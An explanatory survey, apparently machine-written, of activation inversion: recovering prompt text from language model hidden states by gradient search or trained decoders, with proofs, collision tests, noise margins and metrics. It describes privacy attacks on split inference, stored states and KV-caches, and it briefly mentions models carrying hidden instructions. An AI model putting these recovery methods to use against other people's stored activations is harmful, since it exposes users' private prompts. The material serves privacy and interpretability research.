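# Recovering text from language model activations: per-target search versus trained decoders

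## Two ways to get from an activation back to text

Activation inversion is the recovery of a text from the activations that a language model computed while reading it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and activations are the long lists of numbers it computes to make each prediction. Computing an activation from a text takes one run of the model, but there is no ready-made way to recover the text from the activation, so researchers mainly use two methods. A per-target search runs a new optimization for each activation to find a text that reproduces it. A trained decoder is a second model that has learned, from many pairs of activation and text, to write out the text for a new activation in one pass.

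### From text to hidden states

Language models read tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A frequency-based scheme usually picks these units, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces (Halverson, 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*). Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, which is the full set of tokens. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "thanks for all the" might become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number picks out one row of the embedding table, a matrix with one row per token. The row is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, whose values the model learned in training. A token has the same row wherever it occurs, so the model also needs information about word order. The simplest way to supply it is to add another vector for each position.

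These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and returns one vector of the same length per token. Inside the layer, a small feedforward network works on each position separately, while a mechanism called attention adds to each position a weighted sum of information from other positions. Only attention moves information between positions, which is why the vector for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "deposit".

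A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. A prompt of T tokens has T hidden states at each layer, which together make up that layer's full state sequence. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., 2025) lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A 1,000-token prompt therefore produces about four million numbers at every layer. A related model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per state.

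Most current language models process text from left to right. They learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, and a mask prevents them from using later tokens. Before the softmax function turns attention scores into weights, the mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. Every layer applies the same mask, so the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t.

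The first hidden state depends on one unknown token. Once that token is known, the second state also depends on only one unknown token, and so on to the end of the prompt. Anyone with the full sequence of states can therefore work through it one token at a time. Only the last state depends on the whole prompt, so it is the natural target for someone who has a single state and wants the entire text.

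### The inversion problem as a formula

Write $h_\ell(x)$ for the activation that text $x$ produces at layer $\ell$, and $h$ for the target activation, whose text is unknown. Inversion then means solving

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d\big(h_\ell(x'),\, h\big)$$

The goal is to find, among all possible texts $x'$, the one whose activation lies closest to the target. The function $d$ measures the distance. A common choice is the mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two vectors. Another is cosine distance, which compares the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. Dong and colleagues pose the problem for hidden states in this form and add two conditions, that the recovered text share enough of its meaning and enough of its tokens with the original. An attacker hopes to meet these conditions but can't check them without the original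 text, so in practice has only the distance to work with.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) had earlier posed nearly the same problem for text embeddings, searching for the text whose embedding has the greatest cosine similarity to the target. A text embedding is a single vector that an encoder model computes for a whole passage, typically so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. It is similar to the single hidden state, but it is trained to capture similarity of meaning, while a hidden state is used to predict the next token.

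The formula cannot be computed directly because that would require enumerating every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ prompts of ten tokens. Both methods avoid this enumeration.

### A toy case

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the prompt to recover is a, b. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the token embeddings are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1). Suppose also that the model has one layer, which leaves the first token's vector unchanged and adds half of it to the second token's vector, a crude form of attention. The prompt a, b then has the hidden states (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). The table below gives the second hidden state for all nine possible two-token prompts.

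| First token | Second token a | Second token b | Second token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| b | (1, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) |
| c | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Suppose an analyst has the full state sequence and searches for the prompt. She runs the model on a, b and c, and gets (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first of these equals the first target state, so the first token is a. She then tries each token after a, which produces the top row of the table, and finds that b gives the second target state, (0.5, 1). She needs at most six runs. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, the search takes at most T × V runs, or 1.28 million for ten tokens of Llama-3.

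If she has only the last state, (0.5, 1), she can't determine the first token separately. She has to compare whole prompts, of which there are nine here and V^T in general. The choice of target therefore greatly changes the size of the problem, whatever the method.

Practical searches use the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input vectors would bring the activation closer to the target. Some, like the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, use it to decide which tokens to try first. Others, like the method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), use it to adjust a vector that need not match any token until its hidden state fits the target, then look for the real token that belongs in that position.

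The other way is to train a decoder. Its builder runs the language model on many texts, stores each text with its activation, and trains the decoder, a second model, to produce the text from the activation. From the toy table, the decoder could learn that in each coordinate, any half comes from the first token and any whole number from the second. This rule splits (0.5, 1) into (0.5, 0), which is half of a, and (0, 1), which is b. A decoder that has learned the rule returns a, b without running the language model again, even if that prompt was missing from its training examples.

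Training may not produce the rule. A decoder could instead store the other eight examples and return the text of the nearest one. The closest stored state to (0.5, 1) is (0.5, 1.5), so this decoder would output c, b, which has the wrong first token. Anyone who can run the model can catch the mistake by feeding it c, b and seeing that the resulting state is half a unit away from the target.

### Amortization and access

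Real decoders output probabilities. Morris and colleagues train theirs by looking for the weights $\theta$ that make the true text as probable as possible given its vector, on average over a large collection of texts:

$$\theta = \arg\max_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,p(x \mid \phi(x);\, \theta')\,\big]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector that the encoder computes for text $x$. Training a decoder has been described as amortizing the search into the weights of a neural network. Training is one long optimization, after which each activation needs only one pass through the decoder. If training takes time $C$, one search takes $s$ and one decoding takes $r$, the decoder takes less total time once the number of activations exceeds $C / (s - r)$. With hypothetical figures of ten hours for training, one minute for a search and one second for a decoding, that happens after about 610 activations.

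What the builder buys with that payment depends on the training texts. Dong and colleagues bring this out with Bayes' theorem, by which the most probable text for an activation $h$ is the one that maximizes

$$p(h \mid x)\; p(x)$$

The first factor is how well the text accounts for the activation. The second is how likely the text was before seeing the activation, which a decoder learns from its training data. A decoder trained on medical questions therefore favors medical questions. A plain search uses only the fit to the activation. This can hurt when several candidates fit almost equally well but only one is sensible English, and it can help when the true text is unusual.

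The two methods also require different access to the model. A search needs white-box access, meaning the model's weights, so that one can run the model and differentiate through it. Słowikowski and Majewski also include the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the embedding table in white-box access. Training a decoder requires only pairs of texts and their activations, so someone who cannot inspect the weights can still build one by submitting texts and recording the activations. Because many closed models are modified versions of open ones, Dong and colleagues also consider another option for someone without the weights, which is to identify the open model that the activations resemble and run the search on that model.

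### Scoring a recovered text

Researchers grade inversion on test prompts whose text they know, and the common measures can disagree sharply. Exact match is the share of prompts recovered with every token correct. Token accuracy is the share of positions that hold the right token. Token F1 measures overlap regardless of position. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of recovered tokens that occur in the original and recall R is the share of original tokens that occur in the recovered text, and it is usually given on a scale of 0 to 100. BLEU, originally a machine translation score, compares runs of neighbouring tokens. The usual formula takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching runs for lengths of one to four tokens, and lowers the result if the recovered text is too short.

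Let the true prompt be "Anna paid Boris nine euros on Monday", and count each word as one token.

| Recovered text | Exact match | Token accuracy | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris paid Anna nine euros on Monday | 0 | 71 | 100 | 47 |
| Anna paid Boris nine euros on Friday | 0 | 86 | 86 | 81 |
| paid Boris nine euros on Monday | 0 | 0 | 92 | 85 |

The first attempt contains all seven tokens, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1, even though it has the money going the wrong way. The third is missing the first word, so every other word shifts one place to the left and no position is correct. Each of the three graded measures ranks a different attempt highest, and exact match gives all of them zero. The third attempt's error cannot occur when the target is a full state sequence, because the number of vectors reveals the number of tokens. With a single state, the length is also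 unknown.

Exact match also becomes harder to achieve as prompts grow. If a method gets each token right with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, it recovers about 73 per cent of 32-token prompts exactly and almost no 1,000-token prompts, while its F1 stays near 99 at both lengths. Real errors are not independent, since in a left-to-right search one wrong token changes the states of all later ones. Still, an F1 score is hard to interpret without the prompt length and the exact match rate.

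### Who needs inversion

Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, want to find out what an activation encodes. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads one property, such as whether a statement is true, off a hidden state. A probe detects only the property it was trained to read, whereas inversion returns text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that inversion also gives a baseline for auditing: if a probe fails on a hidden state, missing information is not the reason. Researchers also work with vectors that may have no original text to recover, such as the direction along which a probe measures its property or a feature that another network has extracted from many activations. These vectors can be targets for inversion too.

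Privacy researchers focus on cases where activations leave the user's control. In split inference, a phone or laptop runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server that runs the rest, so the text never leaves the device. Some systems store the hidden states of sensitive documents for reuse. Companies may also pass hidden states to outside auditors, who use them to detect false statements or attempts to get round a model's safety training. Dong and colleagues consider a party in one of these positions who follows the agreed rules but keeps the states and later tries to recover the text. The law is unsettled. Nikolaou and colleagues cite a 2024 opinion in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data. They point out that the opinion does not cover hidden states, and they want stored hidden states to carry the same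 legal duties as the prompts behind them. Interpretability and privacy researchers probably need different things from a recovered text. An approximate sentence may be enough to tell an interpretability researcher what a state is about, but for the person whose message leaked, a correct surname can matter more than the rest of the sentence.

For either group, the choice between a search and a decoder depends on how accurately each recovers ordinary prompts, how much compute each uses for the number of activations at hand, and how well each handles activations unlike those in the decoder's training data. It also depends on which targets each can handle: a full state sequence, a single state or a single direction. The two can also be combined in a decoder-started search, which uses the decoder's output as its starting point.

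## What the target is, and how to check an answer

Before turning an activation back into text, an analyst should establish what kind of vector it is. The kind of vector determines how many texts fit it, and therefore whether a recovered text can be correct or only plausible.

### Five kinds of target

A full state sequence, which has one hidden state for every token of the prompt, carries the most information. Picking one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. A hidden state of Llama-3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each, a common precision for running such models, it can hold 65,536 bits. That is nearly four thousand times the number needed to identify one token.

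A single state has 65,536 bits however long the prompt is, enough to encode at most about 3,860 tokens. Above that length, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a state. Such pairs are unlikely to turn up by chance, but because they exist, a proof of uniqueness for very long prompts can hold only for exact real numbers, not for numbers as computers store them.

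A pooled text embedding is also one vector, often the average of an encoder's vectors for all the tokens. Because embeddings are trained to capture similarity of meaning, different texts may have embeddings that are close together. The uniqueness proof below applies only to decoder-only models, which process text from left to right. Słowikowski and Majewski list encoders, in which every token can draw on the whole text, as an open question. There is therefore no guarantee that only one text fits a given embedding.

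A model with Llama-3's vocabulary outputs 128,000 next-token probabilities, but it computes them all from the 4,096 numbers in its last state, so they cannot contain more information than that state. The softmax function also loses a little information, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) nevertheless extends the uniqueness proof to this case, showing that two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same distribution. This result applies to the complete list of probabilities, and an interface that returns only the top five gives an analyst much less information.

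A single direction may have no original text to recover. For example, a probe's direction might run from "false" to "true", and the analyst wants to know which texts move the activation furthest along it. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) calls methods that find or generate such texts "exemplifiers". It distinguishes them from activation inverters, which learn to reconstruct the text behind an observed activation. Many texts may activate a direction strongly, and no single one is the correct answer.

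### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states. A function with this property, in which different inputs always give different outputs, is injective. "Almost surely" is a term from probability theory, and it means that exceptions exist but have probability zero. The proof rests on these assumptions:

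- The model is a decoder-only transformer with at least one attention head in every layer, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are real-analytic, meaning that around every point a power series gives their exact value. This is true of softmax, of the usual normalization and of smooth activation functions such as GELU.
- Its builders drew the starting weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, which gives no single value a positive probability.
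- They then trained it for a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The steps may use single examples, small batches or the whole dataset.

The toy model from the previous section shows why collisions are so rare. It added half of the first token's vector to the second token's vector. If the weight is any number w instead of one half, the prompt a, b ends in the state (w, 1) and the prompt b, a ends in the state (1, w). The squared distance between these states is 2(w − 1)², so the two prompts collide only when w is exactly 1. Checking every other pair of two-token prompts adds two more values of w that cause collisions, 0 and −1. If w is drawn from a normal distribution, the probability that it equals any of these three values is zero.

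The proof repeats this for a whole transformer. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last-token state that prompt $s$ produces when the model has weights $\theta$, and for two prompts $s$ and $s'$ consider

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

Because $h$ is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like the three points on the line above or a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. One example of weights that separate the two prompts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. They switch off the layers if the prompts differ in their last token, so that the last state is the token's embedding plus its position vector, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ earlier, the construction sets one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies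 the token there. The collision set therefore has no volume, and random starting weights miss it with probability one. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the collision sets of all pairs together still have no volume.

Training could undo this only if a gradient step collapsed a region of weights with positive volume onto a set with zero volume. The Jacobian determinant of a gradient step measures how much the step expands or shrinks volume near each point. When all weights are zero, this determinant is $(1-\eta^2 c^2)^d$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state and $c$ is the distance between a uniform guess and the correct next-token distribution. Because this value is greater than zero and the determinant is real-analytic, the determinant can be zero only on a set of zero volume, so no step can collapse a region in this way.

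Exceptions are easy to build on purpose. If two vocabulary items have the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing downstream. Someone could also give two positions the same position vector and tune the other weights to suppress every other trace of word order. Other ways are to use rounding or activation functions with kinks.

Real training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. Builders of large models mostly use the Adam optimizer or a related one. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to smooth optimizers of this sort, but not to clipped gradients, hard limits on the weights or low-precision updates. Large training runs routinely use clipping and reduced precision, so the theorem describes an idealized version of most released models, and the evidence for the models themselves comes from tests.

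### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large web corpora and a set of Python code. They compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs per layer, and counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. They found no collisions in any model they tested.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
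| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Randomly chosen web texts rarely resemble one another, so this test is easier to pass than the number of pairs suggests. For a harder test, the team took the ten prompts whose states lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the resulting states. On Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, this produced about 343 billion pairs, and the states in every pair were again clearly apart. Even so, the tests cover a negligible share of the 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts. Von Strauss independently found no exact collisions among up to 100,000 texts on Llama-3 and Qwen models, and notes that such results support injectivity without proving it.

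Rounding the activations can produce collisions. When von Strauss rounded the stored states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per number, all prompts stayed distinct, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs became identical, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the weights to 8 and 4 bits and found no collisions, and the smallest distances grew. A model with rounded weights is a slightly different function that still outputs fine-grained numbers, whereas rounding the activations removes digits from the target itself.

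### Why a unique answer can still be expensive

Uniqueness means that a search over all prompts would end at the right one if it finished, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find it. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file into a short code, have the same limitation. Two files practically never share a code, and checking a file against a code is fast, but the only known way to recover a file from a good code is by guessing. Hidden states are easier to work with than hashes because they change smoothly with the input vectors, which provides a gradient. However, the gradient describes small continuous changes, and a prompt can only change by whole tokens.

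Token-by-token search needs the full sequence of states, so it cannot recover text from a single state. Nikolaou and colleagues write that exact recovery from the last state is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for it to future work. Their search algorithm, SIPIT, needs the states of all positions. Later papers sometimes overlook this requirement. For example, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) incorrectly describes SIPIT as reconstructing a prompt from its last-token state in linear time.

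Hu and colleagues face the same gap in their study of language models that carry a hidden instruction, such as to love cats, but generate only number sequences. They prove that the instruction fits the model's output probabilities better than any other prompt. They say they do not know how to solve the resulting search problem exactly, so they settle for prompts with a similar meaning.

### How much error a target can carry

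Targets often contain small errors from rounding, added noise or computation on different hardware. Suppose the target is a distance e from the true state, and the nearest wrong candidate's state is a distance m from the true state. The analyst accepts any candidate whose state is within some tolerance of the target. To accept the right text, the tolerance must be at least e. To be sure of rejecting the wrong one, it must be below m − e, because the error may have moved the target directly towards the wrong candidate's state. Both conditions can hold only if e is less than half of m.

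Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their search recovers the whole prompt if the error at each position is below the noise margin, which is half the smallest distance between the states of the tokens that could come next. Von Strauss also proves the reverse. If errors can exceed this margin, the states of two prompts can both land on the midpoint between them, making the prompts impossible to tell apart.

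For the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the published minimum distance of 0.129 gives a margin of about 0.065. With an error of 0.03, any tolerance between 0.03 and 0.099 works. With an error of 0.07, a wrong text may be only 0.059 from the target, closer than the right one. The margin is 0.0005 at the first layer and 0.31 at the last. An error of 0.31, spread evenly over 4,096 entries, is about 0.005 per entry.

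These figures are illustrations, because the published minima come from a sample of web texts, while the theorem depends on the smallest distance among the tokens that could follow one particular prefix. An analyst with the weights can compute that distance by running the model on every possible next token. The published values are best read as orders of magnitude, since the same paper gives 0.620 in one table and 1.274 in another for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at full precision. von Strauss finds that distances grow with depth largely because the vectors get longer, and that they are roughly level after dividing by the average length. An error that is a fixed percentage of the state is therefore about as harmful in the last layer as in the middle.

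The margin also explains the collisions at 4 bits. Rounding to steps of size δ moves each entry by at most δ/2, and the whole vector of d entries by at most √d · δ/2. This is less than half the smallest distance m if δ is less than m/√d. For a state with 4,096 entries, the condition holds if the largest entry is at most about twice m with 8-bit rounding, or an eighth of m with 4-bit rounding. von Strauss estimated m at each layer from the closest one per cent of prompts. The 8-bit condition held at every layer, while the 4-bit condition failed in the deeper layers, where he found the collisions.

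Random noise does much less damage than the worst case. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every entry of a last-layer state of Llama-3.1-8B shifts the state by about 6.4 in total, some twenty times the margin. But the noise points in a random direction, and only the part pointing towards a wrong candidate can make that candidate look better. That part is typically about 0.1. A wrong candidate at distance 0.620 comes out ahead only if it exceeds 0.31, which happens about once in a thousand cases. The true text would be about 6.40 from the target and the wrong one about 6.43. The size of the noise varies by more than that difference, so a fixed tolerance can't separate them, but comparing the two candidates usually will. The true text must be among the candidates for this to work, which a search through a full state sequence can guarantee but a search from a single state can't.

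### When many texts are the answer

Exact recovery is often of little use to an interpretability researcher. Injectivity implies that a last-token state contains every detail of the prompt, including details that shift the state by a thousandth and that later layers may never use. Recovering the exact prompt, which the researcher usually already has, doesn't show which details matter.

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, propose looking at all the texts that produce nearly the same activation. For a target $z$, a function $f$ that gives the activation of a text, and a distance $D$, they define the set

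$$B_\epsilon = \{\, x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

If the texts in the set all have John as their subject and share nothing else, the activation encodes that the subject is John. The researcher chooses the threshold ε. When the target is exact and ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest other state, the set contains a single text and the task is exact recovery. Raising ε adds more texts to the set, and the order in which properties start to vary shows how strongly the activation represents each one.

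Listing the whole set is impossible for long texts, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to write texts from activations and draw many samples from it. They add noise to the activation and make the decoder's choices more random than usual, because a decoder trained to recover the exact text would otherwise produce samples too close to that text. They then run each sample through the original model and record which ones fall within ε.

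In one experiment they trained a two-layer transformer to count letters. Its inputs look like "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8", where the model has to predict the 8 because v occurs eight times before the bar. For an input with three g's, they examined the activation at the g after the bar, with the threshold ε set to 0.1 of the activation's length. Before the first layer's feedforward network, all the samples within the threshold had g after the bar, but some had four g's before it instead of three. After the feedforward network, only samples with exactly three g's were left, so this component had made the count more precise. One layer later, at the colon, samples with c or m after the bar also fell within the threshold if the count was three, so the activation there carried the count but little information about the letter.

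They also tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be Mary. Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads copy the name, using a series of specially designed experiments. For one of these heads, all the sampled texts within the threshold had the same name in the receiving role, while the rest varied. This agrees with the earlier finding and took far less work. Neither injectivity result covers this kind of target, because both concern whole hidden states, not the output of one attention head. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) applies the same approach to models with up to 14 billion parameters.

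Every sample that passes the distance test belongs to the set, but the samples may not be representative of it. If the decoder never writes a certain kind of text, the researcher will think the activation is more specific than it is. Huang and colleagues reply that training penalizes a decoder for missing texts. That is true only for the kinds of text it was trained on. Their case studies offer more direct evidence. In one, they enumerated the inputs and found the samples representative. In others, they wrote texts that contradicted their interpretation of an activation, and all of these texts fell outside the threshold. Writing such counterexamples takes little effort and is worth doing whenever a researcher uses samples to interpret an activation.

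### The re-encoding check

The re-encoding check runs the model on the recovered text and measures how far its activation, at the same layer and position, is from the target. This check exposed the decoder's wrong answer in the toy case. It takes one run and doesn't require knowing the original text. It works best on the recovered token IDs, because converting them to text and tokenizing it again may produce different tokens. The numerical precision and any preceding text, such as a system prompt, should match the original run.

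| Target | What to compare | What an exact match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Full state sequence | The state at every position | The whole prompt, and with a partial match, where the first error is |
| Single state | One state | The whole prompt, but a mismatch doesn't show where the error is |
| Pooled text embedding | Cosine similarity | A text that fits, with no proof that it is the only one |
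| Next-token probabilities | The two distributions | The whole prompt, if the list is complete |
| Single direction | How strongly the text activates the direction | Nothing about an original text |

Słowikowski and Majewski measured how well the check works on full state sequences. Their search through GPT-2 small's last layer chooses one token at a time. If no candidate reproduces the target state within tolerance, it takes the nearest one and continues, so it can make mistakes without stopping. After each token, they computed the mean squared error between the target state and the state the chosen token produces, and kept a running total along the prompt.

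Over a batch of 2,000 prompts of ten tokens, the totals fell into two groups. When the search recovered a prompt exactly, the total stayed near 10⁻¹¹ to the end, a typical difference of about three millionths per entry, which is no more than floating-point error. When it made a mistake, the total jumped at the first wrong token and kept climbing, because the wrong token also altered every later state. By the end of the prompt, the two groups were about ten orders of magnitude apart. An analyst can see this without the original text and can tell from the jump which token to try again. Most of the mistakes involved common words such as "the" and "and", whose embeddings have very similar neighbours, so the check caught confusions between nearly identical vectors as well as gross errors.

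The conditions were nearly ideal, with a small model, short prompts, the same weights on both sides and no noise. Under other conditions the tolerance must be chosen more carefully. In full-precision states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss finds pairs of different prompts within 0.01 of each other in the early layers, but none by the middle of the network. A tolerance of 0.01 is therefore safe halfway through the model but too loose near the start. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes a similar problem with the KV-cache, which stores attention vectors so that they don't have to be recomputed. The attack tries candidate tokens and accepts those whose vectors are close enough to the stored ones. Switching to a statistically derived threshold removed the false matches and raised the attack's success rate to 100 per cent.

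### Where the check falls short

An analyst who can neither run the model nor submit texts to it can only check a candidate text by re-encoding it with a similar open model. The difference between the two models acts like an error in the target. If that error exceeds the noise margin, the correct text may fail the check, so a failure is only weak evidence against a candidate.

Noise can make the check fail even when the correct text is among the candidates. Bell added noise to last-token states, putting more of it on entries that matter less for the model's predictions, and gave an attacker a list containing the true prompt and 50,000 others. When the attacker ranked the prompts by distance from the noisy state, the true one came first at most 0.1 per cent of the time, across 32 combinations of model and layer. In a separate test on GPT-2, a method that recovered 94 per cent of prompts from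 clean states recovered none under this kind of noise. The noise also degrades the model's own predictions, and none of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tested achieved even moderate privacy and moderate usefulness together.

The choice of distance also matters. On Mistral-7B, Bell concentrated the noise in a few directions. An attacker who ranked 500 prompts by ordinary distance then found the right one 7 per cent of the time, compared with 93 to 95 per cent under other noise that harmed the predictions by a similar amount. An attacker who knew the shape of the noise and gave less weight to those directions found the right prompt every time. A check with ordinary distance may therefore fail only because it gives too much weight to the noisy directions.

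When many texts come close and none matches exactly, the distance is a poor guide to which is best. Hu and colleagues scored candidate instructions by how badly they predicted number sequences from the cat-loving model and similar models, so lower is better. The true instructions averaged 0.410 and an empty prompt 0.523. One gradient-based search found nonsense strings that scored 0.452 and never named the animal in 20 attempts. A method that writes fluent prompts scored 0.449 and named it in 7. Someone who looked only at these scores would have had little reason to prefer the fluent prompts.

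## Running a search for one activation

Every search in this section starts from a guess at the input, then repeatedly runs the model on the guess as far as the target's layer, measures the distance between the resulting activation and the target, and uses the gradient to improve the guess. A prompt consists of whole tokens, so at some point the search must turn numbers into tokens. The methods differ mainly in when they do this and whether they check the result.

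### Blending the whole vocabulary

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, put off the choice of tokens until the end. Each position holds a blend of every token in the vocabulary. The search keeps one score $z_k$ per token k, softmax turns the scores into weights $s_k$ that add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings $E(k)$:

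$$\hat{v} = \sum_k s_k\,E(k), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau)$$

The temperature τ is at most 1, and low values concentrate the weight on a few tokens. With F standing for the model's layers up to the target and A for the target activations, gradient descent adjusts the scores at all positions to minimize

$$L = \lVert F(\hat{v}_1, \ldots, \hat{v}_T) - A \rVert^2$$

When it finishes, the search takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

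Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* that this method reached an F1 score of 49.7 on the kind of embeddings it was built for. On Llama-7B, they got 0.4 per cent of tokens right from layer 4 and none from layers 8 and 16. Dong and colleagues tried it on layer 2 of Llama-2 and got an F1 score of zero.

The chain rule shows where the trouble starts. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to the blended vector at one position. With a temperature of 1, the gradient with respect to the score of token k is

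$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = s_k\,\big(E(k) - \hat{v}\big)\cdot g$$

If all tokens start with equal weight, the factor $s_k$ is 1/128,000 for Llama-3, so each score receives almost no gradient. The gradient nearly vanishes again if the weight later concentrates on one token, whether or not that token is the right one. The other tokens then have weights near zero, and the favoured token's embedding almost equals the blend, which makes the bracket nearly zero.

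Qu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the entries of the embedding table behave like random draws with standard deviation σ, then with high probability the absolute values of the gradients of all the scores at one position sum to at most 4σ times the length of g. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and an illustrative σ of 0.01, the average absolute gradient per score is at most about a millionth of the length of g. In their measurements on Llama-7B, the gradients on the scores were almost all close to zero, while those on the blended vectors were not.

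Small gradients may not be the whole explanation, because Adam, the usual optimizer, scales its steps to the recent size of the gradient. Dong and colleagues instead blame local minima, where every small change makes the fit worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere. In their runs the loss levelled off around 10⁻², and no learning rate (the setting that controls step size) got it lower. The number of variables makes such points likely. For Llama-3, the search adjusts 128,000 scores per position to set a vector of 4,096 numbers, so many blends produce the same vector, and a blend can fit the target without any token standing out.

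### Optimizing the input vectors

Both teams dropped the scores and optimized the input vectors directly. In Embedding Recovery, the simpler of two white-box searches by Dong and colleagues, each position starts with a vector of zeros, which goes into the first layer in place of a token embedding. AdamW, a variant of Adam, then updates all the vectors together to bring the model's hidden states closer to the target states. The search has no test for success, so it runs for a fixed number of steps, 50,000 by default, and keeps the vectors from the step with the lowest loss. It converts the vectors to tokens only at the end, replacing each one with the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it.

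Embedding Recovery works well on activations from early layers. From layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, it exactly reproduced 52.6 per cent of 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. From layer 8, exact match fell to 6.1 per cent while F1 stayed at 88, so nearly every recovered prompt contained a few wrong tokens. These were often from other languages. In one prompt, "2/2/2017" became "två017", which begins with the Swedish word for two. From layer 16, F1 was 7.6 on a subset of 200 prompts.

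The cause, according to Dong and colleagues, is that gradients explode with depth. The gradient at the input is the error at the target layer multiplied by the Jacobian of every layer in between. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. If each layer enlarges the gradient, the enlargements multiply. Dong and colleagues measured gradients of about 10¹² at layer 8, which corresponds to a factor of 32 per layer. With gradients this large, a tiny step changes the activation drastically, and the gradient at one point gives little information about where the minimum lies.

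Their second search, Token Basis Selection, describes each input vector through coordinates z in a fixed set of perpendicular directions:

$$\hat{w} = \alpha \arctan(zB)$$

The directions in the matrix B come from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the embedding table, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. The constant α is 5/π, so no entry of the vector can exceed 2.5. With this change, gradients stayed about as large at deep layers as at shallow ones, and the search exactly recovered 48.2 per cent of the short prompts from layer 8, 27.4 per cent from layer 24 and 4.0 per cent from layer 32, the last layer.

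Token Basis Selection probably gets its steadier gradients from the arctangent, which keeps the vectors within bounds and shrinks the gradient on any entry that grows large. Dong and colleagues point out that 4,096 coordinates per token make a search space thirty times smaller than 128,000 scores. But Embedding Recovery also has 4,096 variables per token, so the size of the space can't explain why Token Basis Selection does better. The directions alone can't explain it either, because switching to another set of perpendicular directions doesn't change a gradient's length.

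Neither search checks a token before accepting it, so the results depend heavily on the settings. The table gives F1 scores for Token Basis Selection on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, for the longest prompts in a set of coding questions and a set of mental health questions. The penalty is an extra term that keeps the vectors statistically similar to real embeddings. Dong and colleagues added it because the vectors tended to grow longer than real embeddings, which leads to wrong tokens.

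| Setting | Coding, rate 0.0001 | Coding, rate 0.0005 | Mental health, rate 0.0001 | Mental health, rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default directions | 76.2 | 49.6 | 90.6 | 78.5 |
| Default directions, with penalty | 72.5 | 54.7 | 88.9 | 80.3 |
| SVD directions | 73.9 | 80.7 | 93.3 | 95.0 |

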